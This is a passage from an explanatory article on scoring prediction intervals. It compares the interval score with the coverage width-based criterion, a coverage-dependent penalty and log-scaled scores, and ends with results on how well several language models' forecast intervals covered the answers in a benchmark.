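| −4 and +24 | 30 | 32 | 29.3 |

Each column gives the intervals' scores for a different pair of shares. For shares of 5% and 15%, the baker would choose the interval from −6 to +12, which has the best score in that column. The interval from −4 to +24 doesn't have the best score in the column for its own shares, because its upper endpoint comes from a single calibration error larger than any error in the test sample.

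Scores are not comparable across columns or across coverage targets. If errors are normal, a perfect 80% interval has an expected score of 3.5 standard deviations, a perfect 90% interval 4.1 and a perfect 95% interval 4.7, even though the forecaster is equally good in all three cases. Ranking forecasters by score therefore requires giving them all the same coverage target.

### Which intervals a score can reward

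The interval score puts a forecaster who reports the shortest interval at a disadvantage. For the waiting times in the earlier example, which average 10 minutes, the equal-tailed 80% interval has an expected score of 32.5. The shortest interval is about 6 minutes narrower but has a worse expected score, 36.1, because its upper misses are more frequent. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, in most settings of practical interest, no score exists under which the shortest interval always has the best expected score.

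The reason is that the shortest interval can jump when the distribution barely changes, while an average score changes only gradually. Suppose the baker has two kinds of day, A and B, and can't tell them apart in advance. On both, 20% of the errors are spread evenly between 20 and 50 loaves. The other 80% are spread evenly between 0 and 10 loaves on A days, and between 0 and 20 on B days.

If every day is an A day, the shortest 80% interval runs from 0 to 10. If one day in 1,000 is a B day, that interval contains only 79.96% of the errors. To get back to 80%, the baker has to extend it to 20, because almost no errors lie between 10 and 20.

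No score can always give the shortest interval the best average. Under such a score, the interval from 0 to 10 would have to beat the one from 0 to 20 on A days, say by 1 point, and lose to it on B days, say by 5 points. With one B day in 1,000, the interval from 0 to 10 is still ahead by an average of 0.999 − 0.005, or about 0.99 points, although the correct answer is now 0 to 20. Larger or smaller margins only change how rare the B days have to be.

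The equal-tailed interval has no such jump. Its lower endpoint, 1.25 loaves, moves by less than a hundredth of a loaf when the rare B days appear, and its upper endpoint stays at 35.

This example depends on the gap between 10 and 20 loaves on A days, and the general proof for continuous quantities also needs distributions with gaps. Brehmer and Gneiting prove a separate result for whole numbers, which covers the baker's loaves. It is an open problem whether a suitable score exists for smooth distributions without gaps, such as mixtures of normal curves.

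A score can reward a third kind of interval, the one of a fixed length that is most likely to contain the outcome. Each forecaster gives an interval of, for example, 18 loaves and gets one point for a hit and none for a miss. The average score is the coverage rate, which forecasters can't raise by widening the interval because its length is fixed. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this is essentially the only consistent score for this kind of interval. The 18-loaf interval most likely to contain the outcome is also the shortest interval with that coverage. A baker who wants short intervals could therefore fix the width and compare coverage, but could not choose the coverage in advance.

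### The coverage width-based criterion

Many engineers instead use the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC, which Abbas Khosravi and colleagues introduced. Let W be the average width divided by the range of the actual values, and C the coverage rate. Then

- CWC = W if C is at or above the target
- CWC = W × (1 + e^(η × (target − C))) if C is below it.

A lower score is better. Khosravi and colleagues suggest η = 50. With that value, the factor in brackets is 2.6 when coverage is one percentage point below the target, 13 at five points below, and about 150 at ten.

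CWC is appealing because most people who ask for an 80% interval want at least 80% coverage first and narrow intervals second, and CWC combines a coverage threshold and interval width in one number. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the main measure of this balance.

The pass mark works badly on the baker's data. If the forecast is 100 loaves every day, actual sales have a range of 26. The symmetric interval and the one from −6 to +12 both have a CWC of 18/26, or 0.69, because the size of a miss doesn't affect CWC. If the baker lowers the upper endpoint from +12 to +10, one more error becomes a miss, by one loaf. Coverage falls to 75% and the CWC rises from 0.69 to 8.1, while the interval score rises only from 25 to 26.5. With only 20 errors, whether the penalty applies often depends on luck.

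*Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) gives another example of the jump at the target. Two sets of intervals had similar coverage, but the much narrower set had a CWC of 1.212 and the wider one 0.300. The paper proposes a revised formula.

Because CWC multiplies the penalty by the width, it also gives zero-width intervals a score of zero, the best possible value, however little they cover.

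Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, show that CWC can favour useless intervals even when coverage is exactly on target. Their example is a quantity between 0 and 1 whose values mostly lie near the two ends. The correct 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is 0.966. A forecaster who instead gives the whole range 90% of the time and the single value 0.5 otherwise also has 90% coverage, but the average width is only 0.9, and so is the CWC. Lower is better for both CWC and the interval score, so CWC ranks this forecaster above the correct interval. The interval score ranks the correct interval first, with 0.98 against 1.65.

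The problem also arises without such tricks. In the earlier example with harder Sundays, the fixed interval has the better CWC because it is narrower on average than the separate intervals and has the same overall coverage. Its interval score is 20.8, compared with 18.1 for the separate intervals.

Any measure that uses only the coverage rate and the average width has this weakness. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) uses a version that penalises coverage above the target as much as coverage below it. *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization* (Su, Ting and Ansel, 2018) also uses only coverage and width. It stretches or shrinks each forecaster's intervals about their centres until all have the target coverage, then compares average widths. This removes the cliff and suits the paper's aim of finding the narrowest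 intervals, but the forecaster in Pinson and Tastu's example already has the right coverage and would still win.

Khosravi and Nahavandi's reply to the criticism, *Closure to the Discussion of Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation* (2014), analyses how CWC affected their published intervals and discusses alternative measures.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for ordinary methods. In *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost*, Yao and Franklin (2026) built 90% intervals for simulated air pollution with five versions of XGBoost, a decision-tree method. The versions differ in how they smooth the quantile loss during training. The last column shows the CWC calculated from their rounded figures.

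| Version | Coverage rate | Width (share of range) | Interval score | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber smoothing | 73% | 0.14 | 55.71 | 688 |
| Built-in, unsmoothed | 86% | 0.18 | 49.48 | 1.51 |
| Convolution, Laplace | 91% | 0.19 | 50.26 | 0.19 |
| Convolution, Gaussian | 94% | 0.20 | 51.20 | 0.20 |
| Arctan smoothing | 97% | 0.25 | 53.86 | 0.25 |

The narrowest intervals rank last on both the interval score and CWC. The unsmoothed version, with 86% coverage, has the best interval score by under 2%, but its CWC is eight times that of the Laplace version. Choosing the Laplace version for its coverage would be reasonable, but the eightfold gap in CWC exaggerates the difference between the two.

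Some evidence favours CWC. Wibbeke and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated forecasts for 16 real data sets, then deliberately made them worse. In the most realistic case, they distorted both the forecasts and their stated uncertainty, and counted how many times in 100 runs each measure worsened by at least 3%. CWC was the most dependable measure they tested. The interval score often worsened by less than 3% or even improved.

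These results measure how sensitive each score is to errors in the interval, not whether it rewards honesty. The interval score is flat near its minimum, so small errors raise it only slightly. If forecast errors are normal and a 95% interval is 10% too narrow, its coverage is 92.2% and its interval score is only 2.2% worse than the correct interval's, which is below the 3% threshold. Its CWC is about 4.5 times the correct interval's. CWC is therefore sensitive to low coverage, but so is the coverage rate itself.

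Another test was also unfair to the interval score. Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every forecast by 0.9, which adds a bias but also shrinks the random error by 10%. When the true value is small compared with that error, the forecast becomes more accurate, so the score should improve. Wibbeke and colleagues acknowledge that CWC depends on the choice of η and on a single coverage level, and they recommend a different measure, which compares the predicted spread with the actual errors in groups of similar cases.

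### A steeper penalty for low coverage

Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, reject CWC but also want low coverage to cost more than it does under the interval score. They keep the score's two parts and multiply the miss penalties by a factor that depends on the coverage rate of the whole sample:

1. Set a minimum acceptable coverage, Cₐ = 1 − α − 1.645 × √(α(1 − α)/n), which allows for chance in a test sample of n cases.
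2. If the coverage rate C is at least Cₐ, the factor is 1.
3. If C is lower, the factor is e^(2ρ), where ρ = (Cₐ − C)/(1 − C).

For the baker's 20 test errors, Cₐ is 65.3%. All four intervals in the first table have higher coverage, so their scores stay the same. The interval from −2.5 to +8, which covers half the errors, gets a factor of 1.84, and its score rises from 30 to 46.4.

Schweizer and colleagues explain why they want the extra penalty, but they don't prove that honest intervals still get the best score. In very large samples, honest intervals do get the best score. They have the right coverage, so their factor is 1 and their modified score equals their interval score. Every other interval has an interval score at least as high, and its modified score is at least as high as its interval score because the factor is never below 1.

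In small samples, scoring slightly favors intervals that are too wide. An honest interval sometimes falls below Cₐ by chance. Widening it makes this less likely and at first barely raises the interval score, which is flat near its minimum. For 20 independent normal errors and an 80% target, an interval about 4% wider than the honest one has the best expected score and covers about 82% of outcomes. This distortion fades as the sample grows. It is likely to be larger when misses come in runs, since coverage then falls below Cₐ more often.

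The extra factor may be unnecessary. Schweizer and colleagues advise keeping only methods with acceptable coverage, then picking the one with the lowest modified score. If "acceptable" means at least Cₐ, the factor is 1 for every remaining method, so the choice depends on the ordinary interval score. Someone who wants to penalize misses more heavily than the score for an 80% interval does can ask for a 90% interval instead. This doubles the penalty for each unit of distance between a missed outcome and the interval, and forecasters still have an incentive to report honestly.

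### Comparing quantities of different size

The interval score has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, so an average over bread sales and national budgets would depend almost entirely on the budgets. The simplest remedy is to divide each score by a number fixed in advance, such as the typical size of past changes in that series. This doesn't change which interval is best for each series.

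Dividing the score by the actual value does change which interval scores best. Suppose sales are equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 loaves. The central 80% interval runs from 60 to 140. If the baker divides each day's score by that day's sales, misses on slow days count for more, and the best-scoring interval becomes 56 to 134.

Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms for QuantSightBench, because its 1,000 questions range from fractions to millions. They apply the interval score to the logarithms of both endpoints and of the answer. Since the logarithm preserves order, the true quantiles remain the best report. For a 90% interval,

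log score = ln(u/l) + 20 × ln(ratio by which the answer lies outside).

The answer to the question about the silver shortfall was 117.6 million ounces. An interval from 90 to 130 million would score 0.37. An interval from 60 to 100 million would score 0.51 for its width plus 20 × ln(1.176) = 3.24 for the miss, or 3.75 in total. The scores would be the same if the answer and all the endpoints were a thousand times larger. The method works only with positive numbers, and a lower endpoint of zero makes the width infinite.

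The log score, where lower is better, ranks the models differently than coverage does. GPT-5.1 covers slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 but has a clearly better log score. In a separate test that gave the models background text instead of a search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 covered 72.6% and scored 6.74, while GPT-5.1 covered 76.0% and scored 7.42, both on their highest reasoning settings. Mentioning the 90% target improved GPT-5.4's score from 11.44 to 7.32 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 10.71 to 7.00.

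Qin and Andriushchenko think GPT-5.1 places its intervals better and doesn't compensate for uncertainty by widening them. They also conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 68.0% coverage and a relatively poor score, gives wide intervals that still miss. The score alone isn't enough to conclude this, because a poor score can come from wide intervals or from a few distant misses.

Distant misses probably matter a great deal here. If a model confuses units and misses by a factor of 1,000, that one question adds about 138 points to its total score and 0.14 to its average over 1,000 questions. A miss by a factor of a million adds 0.28 to the average, which is almost as large as the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were worst for the largest answers. For answers above 100,000, most models averaged more than 10, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 23.7.

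Scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also improved when the target coverage rose from 80% to 95%. If the penalty rose with the target, even a perfect forecaster's score would normally get worse. The improvement may therefore only mean that the intervals for the lower targets were far too narrow, and is not a sign of better forecasts at the higher targets.
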